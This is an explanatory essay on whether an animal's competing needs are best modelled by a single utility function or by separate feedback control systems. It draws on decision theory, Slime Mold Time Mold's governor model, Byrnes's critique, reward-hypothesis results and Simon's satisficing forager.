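# One Utility Function or Many Control Systems? Two Models of Motivation and Drives

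## What are a utility function and a control system?

An animal that is hungry, thirsty and cold can usually attend to only one of these needs at a time, because food, water and shelter tend to be in different places. Theories of motivation try to explain how it chooses. In one family of models, the animal combines all its needs into a single quantity (called utility, value or reward, depending on the field) and picks the action likely to yield the most of it. In another, each need, such as food, water or warmth, has its own feedback loop, which works much like a household thermostat. The loops compete for control of the body, and the animal's behaviour results from that competition.

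The two families of models often predict the same behavior. Both predict, for example, that a thirsty animal beside a stream will drink. They differ on whether the animal's choices between food, water and warmth have to be consistent, on what its brain has to compute to make them, and perhaps on why thirst feels different in kind from cold, not just stronger or weaker.

### One number for each outcome

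A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome one number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent (anything that makes choices) prefers. An outcome can combine several conditions, so "fed but cold" gets a number, and so does "warm but thirsty". In decision theory the number usually just records the agent's preferences, and it need not stand for pleasure or anything else inside the agent.

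Most real choices involve some uncertainty, and for these the theory uses expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Take a fox that is both cold and thirsty at dusk. It can go to its burrow, where it will certainly get warm and stay thirsty, an outcome with a utility of 50. Or it can walk to a water hole. If there is water the outcome has a utility of 80, and if the hole is dry the fox ends up cold, thirsty and tired, with a utility of 10. Suppose the chance of water is 70%. The expected utility of the walk is then

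0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 10 = 59,

which beats 50, so the fox walks. If the chance of water drops to 50%, the walk is worth only 45 and the fox goes home. The two options tie when the chance is four in seven, or about 57%.

That tipping point gives the numbers their meaning. An observer who knew none of the fox's utilities could assign 10 to the worst outcome and 80 to the best, vary the chance of water until the fox was indifferent between its two options, and calculate the utility of the warm burrow from that chance. The choice of 10 and 80 is arbitrary, since doubling every utility and adding five would leave all the fox's choices the same. The relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities do matter, because they determine how much risk the fox will take for a drink.

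A utility function puts the values of warmth and water on one scale, but the definition alone does not guarantee that every animal's choices will fit one.

### Round the loop

A control system is a mechanism that senses a variable, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of essays by Slime Mold Time Mold, tries to build a whole psychology out of such systems, starting from a house thermostat.

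The owner has set the thermostat to 72 °F. This is the set point, the value the system maintains. A sensor reads 68 °F, and the comparator subtracts the set point from this reading to get the error, −4 °F. The error goes to an output, here a switch that turns on the furnace. As the house warms, the error shrinks, and when it reaches zero the furnace turns off. The loop keeps running because the temperature changes again when someone opens a door, the sun reaches the windows, or heat leaks through the glass. Engineers call these outside influences disturbances. Without them, one burst of heat would be enough and the house wouldn't need a thermostat.

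The loop can correct only errors that its output can reduce. A thermostat that controls a furnace but no air conditioner can't cool a house that is at 78 °F. The thermostat also responds to its reading, which may differ from the real temperature. If someone ties a string around the coil so that it always reads 60 °F, the furnace will run at full power, however hot the house gets, until the string comes off or the furnace breaks.

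It matters, too, how strongly the output responds to a given error. Suppose that every ten minutes the furnace makes up half of the missing degrees while the house leaks one degree. Starting from 68 °F, the house goes to 69, then to 69.5, and creeps up towards 70 °F. There the furnace replaces exactly the one degree that the house loses, and the temperature stays put, two degrees short of the set point, with no part out of order. (Engineers can cure this by making the output build up for as long as an error lasts.)

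Thirst works the same way. In Slime Mold Time Mold's account, the variable is the concentration of the blood, or more precisely plasma osmolality, which measures how many dissolved particles the liquid part of the blood contains. In people it stays at around 280 to 295 milliosmoles per kilogram. Suppose the set point is 290 and a long walk in the heat pushes the concentration up to 300. The error is +10, positive this time because the variable is above its set point. The output is to search for water and drink it, which dilutes the blood and reduces the error. Sweat and salty food are the disturbances. The output may be a short walk to the bowl for a cat, or digging a well for an elephant in the dry season. The kidneys also regulate this variable, but they do it inside the body by making the urine more or less concentrated, while thirst acts through behaviour.

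A house thermostat's error can be negative or positive, but a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. William Powers, an American control theorist whom Slime Mold Time Mold quote on this point, concluded that a comparator made of neurons can register error in only one direction. The body would then need one loop against cold and another against heat. Slime Mold Time Mold add that sick people sometimes feel hot and cold at once, which they think a single loop could not produce. That argument is weaker, because two temperature sensors in different parts of the body might produce both feelings without a second loop.

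Slime Mold Time Mold infer the set point from the result of behaviour. Behaviour brings blood concentration back to 280–295, so they conclude that this range is the target, and it brings thirst to zero, so they conclude that thirst is the error. This inference is a bit hasty, because a system can come to rest away from its set point, as the leaky house did at 70 °F with its set point at 72. Other systems come to rest without having a set point at all. If a tap runs into a basin with the plug out, the water may rise until its own pressure drives it out as fast as it comes in, and the level then holds steady.

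Steven Byrnes, a researcher who writes about the algorithms of the brain, raises a related objection in *Re SMTM negative feedback on negative feedback*, a long reply to the series. His example is a group of neurons heavily involved in hunger, found in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. A hormone from the empty stomach excites them, while one hormone from the full gut and another from fat cells inhibit them. Their outputs reach circuits for pain tolerance and for burning energy to keep warm, as well as the systems that make eating attractive. Byrnes agrees that this is feedback control but doubts that anyone could identify the set point, the comparator and the error signal in it. He seems right about that, but the second family of models requires separate feedback for separate needs, and it could still hold even if few of the loops look like the thermostat in the diagram.

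### Scalars and vectors

An animal that is hungry, thirsty and cold has at least three errors at once. These errors form a vector, an ordered list of numbers, with one number for each need. A scalar is a single number, such as a temperature or a utility.

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of learning machines with built-in needs and emotions, illustrates the idea with two needs, energy and water. The error vector lists the size of the difference between each need's level and its set point, always in the same order. An animal that is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water has the error vector (3, 4). An animal at (4, 3) is hungrier and less thirsty.

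Turning the list into a scalar requires choosing among many possible rules. One option is to add up the errors, perhaps weighting each by the importance of its need. Another is to plot the animal's condition as a point on a graph, with energy on one axis and water on the other, and measure the straight-line distance to the set point.

| Errors (energy, water) | Sum | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
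| (3, 4) | 7 | 5 |
| (7, 0) | 7 | 7 |
| (6, 0) | 6 | 6 |

The sum is 7 for both the animal at (3, 4) and the one at (7, 0), although the first badly needs water and the second needs none. The rules also rank conditions differently, since (3, 4) is worse than (6, 0) by the sum but better by distance. So whoever reduces the list to one number loses some information and also decides, intentionally or not, how needs trade off against each other.

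Psychologists use the word drive for an internal state, such as hunger, that pushes behaviour towards meeting a need. Moerland and colleagues use it both for the error of a single need and for the total over all needs, which can confuse readers who move between fields. Their total also shows that a model can belong to both families, since it combines separate errors into a single quantity for the agent to reduce.

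### Where the dispute comes from

The idea of utility comes from economics and decision theory, while the control-system view comes from physiology and engineering. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood concentration within a range that supports life. In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull applied the idea to learning with his theory of drive reduction, in which animals learn the actions that reduce a drive. Hull also held that an animal's current needs all contribute to one general drive, so his theory doesn't fit fully into either model. Around the same time, Norbert Wiener and Arturo Rosenblueth were bringing together the control problems of engineering and biology in a field named cybernetics, from the Greek word for a steersman. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist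 W. Ross Ashby gave the name essential variables to the quantities an organism must keep within limits to stay alive.

Powers went further in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that animals vary their actions to keep what they perceive close to a reference value. For example, a driver in a gusty crosswind keeps adjusting the steering so that the car stays in its lane. For Powers, the driver is controlling their view of the lane, using whatever steering movements keep that view steady.

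*The Mind in the Wheel*, a series written under the collective pseudonym Slime Mold Time Mold, revived the dispute in 2025. The group came to the subject from work on obesity, where they thought of body weight as something the body defends around a set point. They call the mind's control systems governors. They present the series as a proposal, and in its closing parts they ask other people to run the experiments and build the computer models. They also admit that they do not know how to measure a governor's error directly, or even in what units. Until someone can measure it, the theory will have to rely on evidence that other people gathered for other purposes. In *A new paradigm for psychology research* (2025), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, they conceded that they cannot yet write down the specific, testable rules they are aiming at. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, a friend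 of theirs, introduced the series in his newsletter, Experimental History, with the remark that "it's maybe right, it's probably wrong".

### Description, mechanism and feeling

People arguing about the two families of models tend to confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether one utility function can describe the animal's behaviour, whether the animal's brain computes one quantity, and whether discomfort is one quantity.

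A utility function used as a description covers only what a system chooses, and it can be surprisingly easy to write. For example, we can give every temperature a utility equal to minus its distance from 72 °F, so that 68 °F scores −4, 70 °F scores −2 and 72 °F scores 0. A thermostat with both a furnace and air conditioning then behaves roughly as if it were maximising utility. But the person who wrote down the scores ranked the temperatures. The thermostat contains only an error signal and a switch, with no list of possible actions and no search for the best one. So even a utility function that fits an animal's behaviour perfectly does not show what is going on in the animal's head.

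The real disagreement between Slime Mold Time Mold and Byrnes is about mechanism. Slime Mold Time Mold think that the mind does not represent value, and that each governor only tracks how actions change its own error. One of their arguments is that nothing is always rewarding, since the first doughnut after a long day is rewarding and the tenth is not. Byrnes, who believes that the brain does have signals for reward and value, replies that eating a doughnut when hungry and eating one when full are different events, and that a brain can give them different values. Byrnes has the better argument here, because a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and how full the eater is forms part of the outcome. But his reply shows only that a brain could have such signals, and finding out whether brains do have them takes experiments.

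How a brain makes choices doesn't settle how its drives feel. A brain could compute a single value for choosing while hunger and cold still felt quite different, or many separate loops could run the body while the person felt only a vague unease. Slime Mold Time Mold, who identify emotions with error signals, suggest that there are as many ways to feel bad as there are variables under control, but only one way to feel good, because correcting any error produces the same happiness. Mastroianni doubts that there is only one way to feel good. Reaching a toilet just in time and getting a high mark after a month of study both feel good, but to him they feel like different kinds of good, since the first is intense and soon over and the second lasts all day.

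## Can competing needs always be put into one utility function?

Competing needs can often be put into one utility function, but not always. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences fit a utility function, so the answer depends on whether an animal with several needs has preferences of that kind.

Their theory compares lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, like the fox's walk to the water hole, and a certain outcome is just a lottery with one entry. Von Neumann and Morgenstern laid down four axioms for an agent's preferences among lotteries:

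- Completeness: faced with any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. Indifference counts as a comparison, while having no opinion doesn't.
- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good for it as B. The fox had such a break-even point when the chance of water was four in seven.
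- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.

They proved that an agent whose preferences obey all four axioms has a utility function and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility obeys the axioms. The function is unique apart from its zero point and its unit, which are as arbitrary as the 10 and 80 in the fox's case.

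The proof constructs the numbers from the preferences, so it doesn't show what goes on inside the agent. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that a utility of, say, 4.3 has meaning only through the ranking it helps to express.

### A thermostat that maximises

An observer can describe a thermostat as maximising minus its distance from 72 °F or, equally well, minus the square of that distance, −(T − 72)². The slope of the squared curve is proportional to the error, so a furnace that burns in proportion to the error heats most where the curve is steepest and stops at the peak, 72 °F.

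It is less clear what anyone learns from this. Both functions rank the temperatures in the same order and differ only in how they rank gambles. Given a choice between a certain 70 °F and a coin flip between 72 °F and 68.5 °F, an agent with the squared function takes the certain 70 °F (−4 against an average of about −6.1), while an agent with the plain one takes the coin flip (an average of −1.75 against −2). A thermostat never chooses between gambles, so its behavior can't show which function is right.

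The redescription can also be wrong. The leaky house settled at 70 °F, where its utility was −4, although the furnace could have burned harder. Moving the peak of the curve to 70 would fit this result, but on a colder day, when the house leaks two degrees every ten minutes instead of one, the same thermostat settles at 68 °F and the peak has to move again. Another option is to add a cost for fuel and choose its size to fit. Enough of these adjustments will make a utility function fit any behaviour, so it explains behaviour only when it is fitted to one set of choices and then predicts others. For the thermostat, the diagram of the loop does this better because it predicts both resting temperatures without adjustment.

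### Air before food

An animal that cannot breathe ignores its other needs. Suppose this priority is absolute, so that no amount of food makes up for any risk of suffocation, however small. If the animal prefers a large meal to a small one, continuity requires some lottery between the large meal and suffocation to be exactly as good as the small meal. But the animal prefers the small meal to any lottery with a risk of suffocation, and without that risk the large meal is certain, which it prefers to the small one. No lottery is exactly as good as the small meal, so continuity fails. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) give this argument in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* for any outcome that an agent treats as infinitely bad.

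In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that violates continuity but obeys the other three axioms still ranks lotteries by expected utility, except that each utility is an ordered list of numbers. The agent compares two lists the way a dictionary orders words, by their first entries, and looks at the second entries only if the first are equal. If the first entry is the chance of continuing to breathe and the second is the amount of food, the agent prefers (1.00, 1) to (0.99, 100).

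No single utility function can represent such a list. Each level of air would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the levels of food, and these intervals could not overlap. But air can take a continuous range of levels, and the number line cannot contain that many separate intervals.

Animals probably don't have priorities this strict. A seal that dives for fish accepts some risk of drowning to get food. Strict priority would also make food almost irrelevant, because food would matter only between options with exactly the same risk of suffocation. An ordinary utility function that falls very steeply as air runs out predicts the same panic in a choking animal and is still consistent with the seal's diving. Shakerinava and colleagues themselves think that strict ordering suits only goals that an agent cannot trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

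### Needs with no exchange rate

Completeness seems easier to doubt. *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves as finding it "very dubious". An animal might have no way to determine how much water a meal is worth.

Suppose an animal has one utility function for food and another for water, with no exchange rate between them. An orchard scores 8 for food and 2 for water, a hedge scores 5 and 1, and a pond scores 3 and 7. The animal prefers the orchard to the hedge, because the orchard is better on both counts. It has no preference between the orchard and the pond, because each is better on one count. A small improvement to one place can distinguish this from indifference. If rain leaves a puddle in the orchard and raises its water score to 3, an indifferent animal should choose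 the orchard, since any improvement breaks a tie, but an animal that cannot compare the two places still has no preference, because the pond is still better for water.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, built a theory for preferences of this kind. He looked for one utility function that agrees with every preference the agent has. The sum of the two scores is such a function here, since it ranks the orchard (10) above the hedge (6). But the sum also ranks the improved orchard (11) above the pond (10), a preference the animal lacks. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this by using a set of utility functions. The agent prefers one lottery to another only when every function in the set agrees, and has no preference when they disagree. They proved that such a set exists for any preferences that obey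 transitivity, independence and a somewhat stronger form of continuity, provided the range of outcomes is mathematically well behaved. They studied such preferences partly because a decision maker may be several agents with different objectives, and an animal with a separate loop for each need fits that description quite well.

McCarthy and colleagues went further and dropped both completeness and continuity. Independence and transitivity are then enough for a representation that uses lists of numbers and combines the two constructions.

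Still, the animal must eventually choose between the orchard and the pond. Habit may settle the choice, or which place is nearer, or what the animal is already doing. Seeing it walk to the pond doesn't tell an observer whether it preferred the pond, so a gap in its preferences would be hard to spot without something like the puddle test. But if its brain chooses by weighing hunger against thirst, it does have an exchange rate between them.

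### Counting heads or adding strengths

Majority voting among the needs is one way to settle the choice without an exchange rate between them. Suppose an animal is hungry, thirsty and cold, and can go to one of three places. The orchard (A) has plenty of fruit and a wall that blocks the wind, but no water. The river (B) has plenty of water and a few shoots to eat, but a bitter wind. The burrow (C) is warm and has a damp wall to lick, but no food. From best to worst, the places rank A, B, C for relieving hunger; B, C, A for relieving thirst; and C, A, B for relieving cold.

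Suppose the three drives choose between two places at a time, with one vote each. The orchard beats the river by two votes to one, because only thirst favours the river. The river beats the burrow two to one, because only cold favours the burrow. The burrow beats the orchard two to one, because only hunger favours the orchard. Each drive has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described for human voters in 1785. A utility function would have to give the orchard a higher number than the river, the river a higher number than the burrow, and the burrow a higher number than the orchard, which is impossible.

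An animal built like this would keep going from the orchard to the burrow, from the burrow to the river and from the river back to the orchard, for as long as its needs stayed the same. In practice its needs would change, since it would presumably eat some of the fruit.

Majority voting ignores how much each drive has at stake. If a very thirsty animal's drives can cast votes of different strengths, the same rankings might look like this:

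| Place | Hunger | Thirst | Cold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard (A) | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| River (B) | 3 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Burrow (C) | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The river ranks first, the orchard second and the burrow third. No choice of strengths could make the ranking circular again, because the totals are numbers and numbers have an order. The last column is an additive utility function, the simplest kind with several needs, in which the utility of an action is the sum of what it offers to each need.

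Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that governors vote for actions according to their errors, or expected changes in those errors, and that the action with the most votes wins. They reject the idea that the mind represents value. But an animal that adds up votes of different strengths and takes the action with the largest total is choosing by a utility function at that moment, whatever the total is called. Separate control systems are therefore compatible with a single scale.

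The total votes for each action work as a single utility function only if the votes for an action don't depend on what else is available. Slime Mold Time Mold leave open whether a governor has a fixed stock of votes to divide among actions. Suppose it does, and hunger gives 6 votes to the only orchard while cold gives 5 to the burrow. The animal goes to the orchard. With a second, identical orchard, hunger's votes split 3 and 3, and the animal goes to the burrow instead. No single utility function for the places can produce both choices. For the totals to behave as expected utilities, each need must also give an uncertain action the probability-weighted average of the votes for its possible outcomes.

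### The same animal an hour later

The votes in the table apply only to one moment. After a long drink, thirst has little influence, and the animal that chose the river now chooses the orchard. Its utility function need not have changed. Byrnes's reply about the doughnuts, that eating when hungry and eating when full are different events, applies here too. Drinking when thirsty and drinking after thirst is quenched are also different events, so a single utility function can give them different values.

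Suppose a utility function assigns values to states of the body: 100 to being fed and watered, 60 to being fed but thirsty, 50 to being watered but hungry, and 0 to being both hungry and thirsty. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty prefers a meal (which takes it to 60) to a drink (which takes it to 50). Once fed, it prefers a drink (100) to a second meal (60). Its preference between food and water has reversed, but the utility function has stayed the same.

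This answer is correct, but it can make the theory impossible to test. If any difference in circumstances can make a new outcome, then "the orchard when the river was the alternative" can be one too, and even the circle of majority votes no longer counts as a violation. The theory can fail a test only if someone decides beforehand which differences count. Bodily state is a reasonable difference to count because a researcher can measure it separately from the choice.

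*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes the extreme case, in which the outcome is the agent's entire history. The value of each new experience is then the utility of the history with that experience minus the utility of the history without it. Any preferences among histories that obey the four axioms fit this scheme. But to work out the value of one more doughnut, the agent may have to remember everything that has happened to it, which no real agent can do. A body offers a sort of shortcut, because a full stomach is a record of recent meals.

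### Goals that stretch over time

Bowling and colleagues examined the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Sutton's hypothesis is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of these rewards over time. For an agent with limited memory, the interesting case is a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience.

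The four axioms are not enough to guarantee a Markov reward, so Bowling and colleagues added a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Together the five are both necessary and sufficient. The utility of an experience t followed by a future h is then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r is the reward for t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts whatever comes later.

The fifth axiom is easiest to follow when γ is 1, so that nothing is discounted. Suppose one coin flip decides between a meal now and a cold night followed by a drink, and another decides between a drink now and a cold night followed by a meal. Both flips involve the same three things with the same probabilities, and differ only in whether the cold night delays the drink or the meal. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two flips. When γ is below 1, the coin's odds change to allow for impatience. In general,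 an experience may shrink the difference between two futures by a fixed factor, but it may not enlarge or reverse it.

Bodily needs seem to break this rule all the time. An animal may prefer a drink to a meal before a cold night but a meal to a drink afterward, because keeping warm burns energy. The solution is again to let the agent sense its own hunger. Eating while starving and eating while slightly hungry are then different experiences, which can have different rewards.

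In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found goals that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move in the same direction", for an agent that moves on a grid and perceives only its position. The agent can pick any of the four directions as long as it keeps to it. But any reward based on position and action that makes all four of these policies optimal also makes some policies that change direction optimal.

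The reason is easier to see in a version with needs. An animal will visit two places, and at each it can either eat or drink. It should do one of each, in either order. Suppose the reward depends only on the place and the action, and that both good plans are worth 10 in total. Together, the two good plans include every combination of place and action exactly once, and so do the two bad plans, eating twice and drinking twice. The bad plans must therefore also add up to 20, so at least one is worth 10 or more. No rewards of this kind can make both good plans better than both bad ones. If the animal can also sense whether it has already eaten, a second meal can earn less, and the problem disappears. Bowling and colleagues similarly note that the original example violates the fifth axiom and that a richer description of the agent's state can repair it.

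Such goals are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random for small artificial environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. The researchers also gave an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports when none does.

Limits on averages cause a different problem. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible on average while keeping its average risk of freezing at or below 10%. It prefers a trip with 5 meals and a 10% risk to one with 8 meals and a 15% risk, because the second exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether it makes the trip or stays at home, where there is no food and no risk. The first trip then averages 2.5 meals at a 5% risk, and the second averages 4 meals at 7.5%. Both are within the limit, so the animal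 now prefers the second. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that limits on averages can also violate continuity. A limit on the body's actual state, such as its temperature, doesn't cause these problems, because a utility function can drop sharply when temperature leaves the safe range.

Several rewards can express more goals than one. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some list of Markov rewards can pick out any set of acceptable deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues answer that the extra goals violate at least one of the axioms. That is true, but it counts against those goals only for someone who already accepts the axioms as a standard for goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues more cautiously that anyone who writes down a single reward has imposed all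 five axioms on the goal, including a ban on values that cannot be compared, and should check whether the axioms suit that goal.

An agent can give up continuity and lose surprisingly little. Shakerinava and colleagues extended Hausner's ordered lists to rewards over time and found that, given enough discounting, one fixed policy is still best from every starting point. An animal with strict priorities could therefore plan much as an ordinary reward maximiser does. Less is known about satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting whatever is good enough. Satisficing seems closer to what a control system does when it stops at zero error. Abel and Ho list it among the goals that go beyond Markov reward, and say it is unknown whether the standard step-by-step methods of computing a best policy would work for it.

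## How would an animal with several control systems decide what to do?

An animal hardly has to decide what to do if its stores are large enough and its environment is right. Herbert Simon argued this in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), where he asked how simple a creature's way of choosing could be while still keeping it alive. In his memoir, *Models of My Life* (1991), he describes the result as a design for meeting many needs well enough without "superhuman powers of intelligence and computation".

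### Simon's forager

Simon's organism moves through a maze of branching paths. A few branch points, scattered at random, hold enough food for a meal, and the rest are bare. The organism can see a few moves ahead. It picks its paths at random until it sees food, then goes straight there and eats. It rests when it has enough stored.

Four numbers determine whether it survives. Let d be the number of paths leading on from each point, v the number of moves it can see ahead, p the proportion of points with food, and H the number of moves its stores will last. Each move brings dᵛ new points into view. Food at the edge of its view takes v moves to reach, so the organism must see some within H − v moves, and in that time it looks at N = (H − v) × dᵛ points. The chance that none of them has food, and the organism starves, is

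(1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose that ten paths lead on from each point, that one point in 10,000 has food, and that an organism stores enough energy for 100 moves. An organism that sees three moves ahead can check 97,000 points while it still has enough energy to reach any food it sees, and it starves in about one search out of 16,000. An organism that sees only two moves ahead can check 9,800 points and starves in 38% of its searches. Better reasoning wouldn't help either organism, because the paths give no clues about where the food is.

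Sight uses no energy in this model. *How Smart Should a Forager Be?* (2022) studies a similar forager whose metabolism rises with the distance at which it can detect food. When that distance is very small, increasing it reduces the forager's survival, at least in the one-dimensional version. The maze also makes searching easier than open ground would, because every move shows the organism new places, while a random walker on a plain keeps returning to places it has already been. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, shows how much fairly direct movement helps when food is rare.

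Adding a second need, such as water, complicates things only a little. The organism has to start looking for food when its stores will last H more moves. If it can store enough for another μ moves, it is free for μ moves after each meal. When finding food takes M moves on average, the organism spends a fraction M / (M + μ) of its time on food, which is a tenth if M is 10 and μ is 90. If water takes 20 moves to find and the organism can wait 80 moves before looking for it, water takes up a fifth of its time, leaving 70% for sleep and everything else. As long as these fractions add up to less than one, the organism has time for every need.

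In Simon's model, the organism looks for food and water on the same walk and goes to whichever it sees first. If it sees both at once, it goes to the one with the higher M/S, where M is the average number of moves needed to find that item and S is the number of moves its remaining store will last. Suppose food takes 10 moves to find and the organism has enough for 30, while water takes 20 moves to find and it has enough for 40. The ratio is 1/3 for food and 1/2 for water, so it goes to the water, even though its food will run out sooner, because water is harder to find again. The chance of failing to find an item within S moves is roughly e^(−S/M), which is 5% for food and 14% for water. Simon also describes a simpler rule, under which the organism keeps looking for whatever it ran short of first. That wastes time, but an organism with ample stores has time to spare.

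Simon concluded that an organism can serve several needs without a utility function or any rate of exchange between them. His simplest rule supports this because it checks each store against its own threshold and never compares hunger with thirst. The rule that uses M/S supports it less well because it puts both needs on one scale, the share of the remaining time that a search would use up, and serves whichever need scores higher. An observer could also describe an organism using either rule with a utility function that is 1 if it survives and 0 if it dies. But Simon was asking what has to be inside the organism, and one that can survive on his simplest rule needs no common scale.

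Whether the organism can rely on this rule depends on its environment. In the maze, food and water lie at random points, independently of each other, so a search for food doesn't lead away from water. Each heap of food is a full meal, so the organism gains nothing by comparing heaps. There are no predators. If food and water tended to lie in different regions, each trip towards one would take time away from finding the other, and the order of the trips would matter. Miłkowski points out in *Models of Environment* that Simon himself noticed a resemblance between the organism and the simple light-steered robots built by the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Those robots also relied heavily on their surroundings.

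The organism's needs also have to be modest. Simon turned the model into a short story, "The Apple", about a man, Hugo, who lives alone in a castle of long rooms with one-way glass doors. Hugo can see five or six rooms ahead, and a few rooms have a table laid with food. Searching takes him about three hours a day and leaves him ten idle hours. One day he walks past a table with rye bread because he wants white. At first the longer searches only use up his idle time. But someone who prefers some foods to others has to decide how much walking a white loaf is worth, an exchange rate that Simon's organism didn't need.

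### Votes for and against

Slime Mold Time Mold's voting scheme is meant for creatures whose needs conflict. A mechanism they call the selector counts the governors' votes. It allows actions that use different parts of the body to happen at the same time, so a person can chew while driving.

*One Utility Function or Many Control Systems?* sometimes bases votes on current error and sometimes on predicted change, and the two rules produce different behaviour. Suppose an animal has a hunger of 10 and a thirst of 2. If votes equal the current error, hunger gives 10 votes to a full meal and 10 to a single berry, so both attract the animal equally. Making votes equal the predicted change solves this, because a berry that reduces hunger by 1 gets only one vote. But then a mouthful that takes hunger from 10 to 8 gets two votes, and so does a sip that takes thirst from 2 to 0, although the hunger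 is much more pressing.

A curve can solve that problem. If votes equal the drop in the squared error, the mouthful gets 100 − 64 = 36 votes and the sip gets 4. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that votes may rise along a different curve for each governor, as in *The Sims*, a computer game whose characters have needs. Breathing would then get more votes than hunger for the same error, or perhaps breathing produces larger errors. They leave this open, and nobody can tell the two possibilities apart from the animal's behavior without measuring the errors directly.

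Basing votes on predicted change also explains caution. A person in no pain will still avoid touching a hot stove. The pain governor's error is zero, so it would have no influence if votes were based on current error. With votes based on predicted change, it can oppose touching the stove before anything hurts.

Slime Mold Time Mold also leave open whether a governor votes for one action at a time or several. They think several is more likely, because this explains why hamburgers are popular. A hamburger can get votes from the separate governors for salt, fat and calories. It also matters whether a governor has to divide a fixed number of votes among its options, as the previous section showed. Votes may also come from two sources that aren't governors. Slime Mold Time Mold suggest that curiosity votes for actions whose consequences the governors find hardest to predict, and that an "executive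 function" votes for things like writing term papers, which no governor votes for. The executive function has few votes, so term papers are hard to write.

### A threshold or a better plan?

Animals often do nothing, but a simple vote would always produce a winner. Slime Mold Time Mold therefore add a gate that sets votes below a minimum to zero. Without it, they argue, a slightly hungry person would leave the house for a meal, and someone a fraction of a degree too warm would keep taking a sweater off and putting it back on.

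The model doesn't specify whether its gate, a minimum number of votes, applies to each governor or to the total for each action. Suppose that the minimum is 10 votes and that the governors for salt, fat and calories each have 4 votes for a hamburger. If the gate applies to governors, none of the three can vote, and the person stays at home. If it applies to actions, the total is 12, and the person goes out for the hamburger. An experimenter could in principle distinguish the two gates by giving people several small needs that one food would satisfy. If the gate applies to governors, one with a tiny error cannot vote, so the pain governor cannot stop someone from touching a hot stove unless they are already in pain. The gate would have to use predicted errors instead of current ones.

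Byrnes doubts that there is a gate at all. He argues that the brain compares whole plans, such as going out for a meal and staying at home to watch television. People usually have an innate drive to save energy, which counts in favour of staying at home. A slight hunger counts only a little in favour of going out, so the person stays in. His account still has a kind of threshold, but it applies to the plan as a whole, after the brain has weighed everything for and against it. He thinks that people carry out a plan only if it seems good on balance. In deep depression every plan seems bad, and the person may lie in bed unable to move.

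The two explanations differ on what should happen when food is closer. Suppose the effort of going out counts 5 against eating and hunger counts 3 for it. In Byrnes's account, the person stays at home, but would eat if the food were in the next room and the effort counted only 1. A fixed gate at 4 would block a hunger of 3 in both cases. People do pick at a bowl of nuts within reach when they would never go out to buy some, which favours Byrnes, although the taste of the nuts may also add votes for eating. Effort can explain the sweater example too. Taking a sweater off and putting it on again is a nuisance, and a brain that takes this into account needs no separate mechanism to prevent it.

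A threshold can still be useful because it saves the work of comparing plans. Simon's organism starts looking for food whenever its stores fall to a certain level, which can be set in advance because the maze never changes. Comparing plans seems worth the trouble for an animal whose distance to food varies from day to day.

### Why persistence matters

Slime Mold Time Mold's selector also requires a winning margin, so an action happens only if it beats the runner-up by enough votes. If drinking coffee has 151 votes and running for the bus has 152, the lead is too small, and the person stands there and misses the bus. They compare this to the philosophers' tale of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay.

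Taken literally, a margin of this kind would make a hungry and thirsty animal stand still until it died if its two needs were equal and grew at the same rate. A margin is much more useful if it favors whatever the animal is already doing, so that an eating animal keeps eating until its thirst exceeds its hunger by a certain amount. Engineers call this hysteresis. Thermostats often have it too, turning the furnace on at 71 °F, say, and off only at 73 °F, so that the furnace doesn't start and stop every few seconds.

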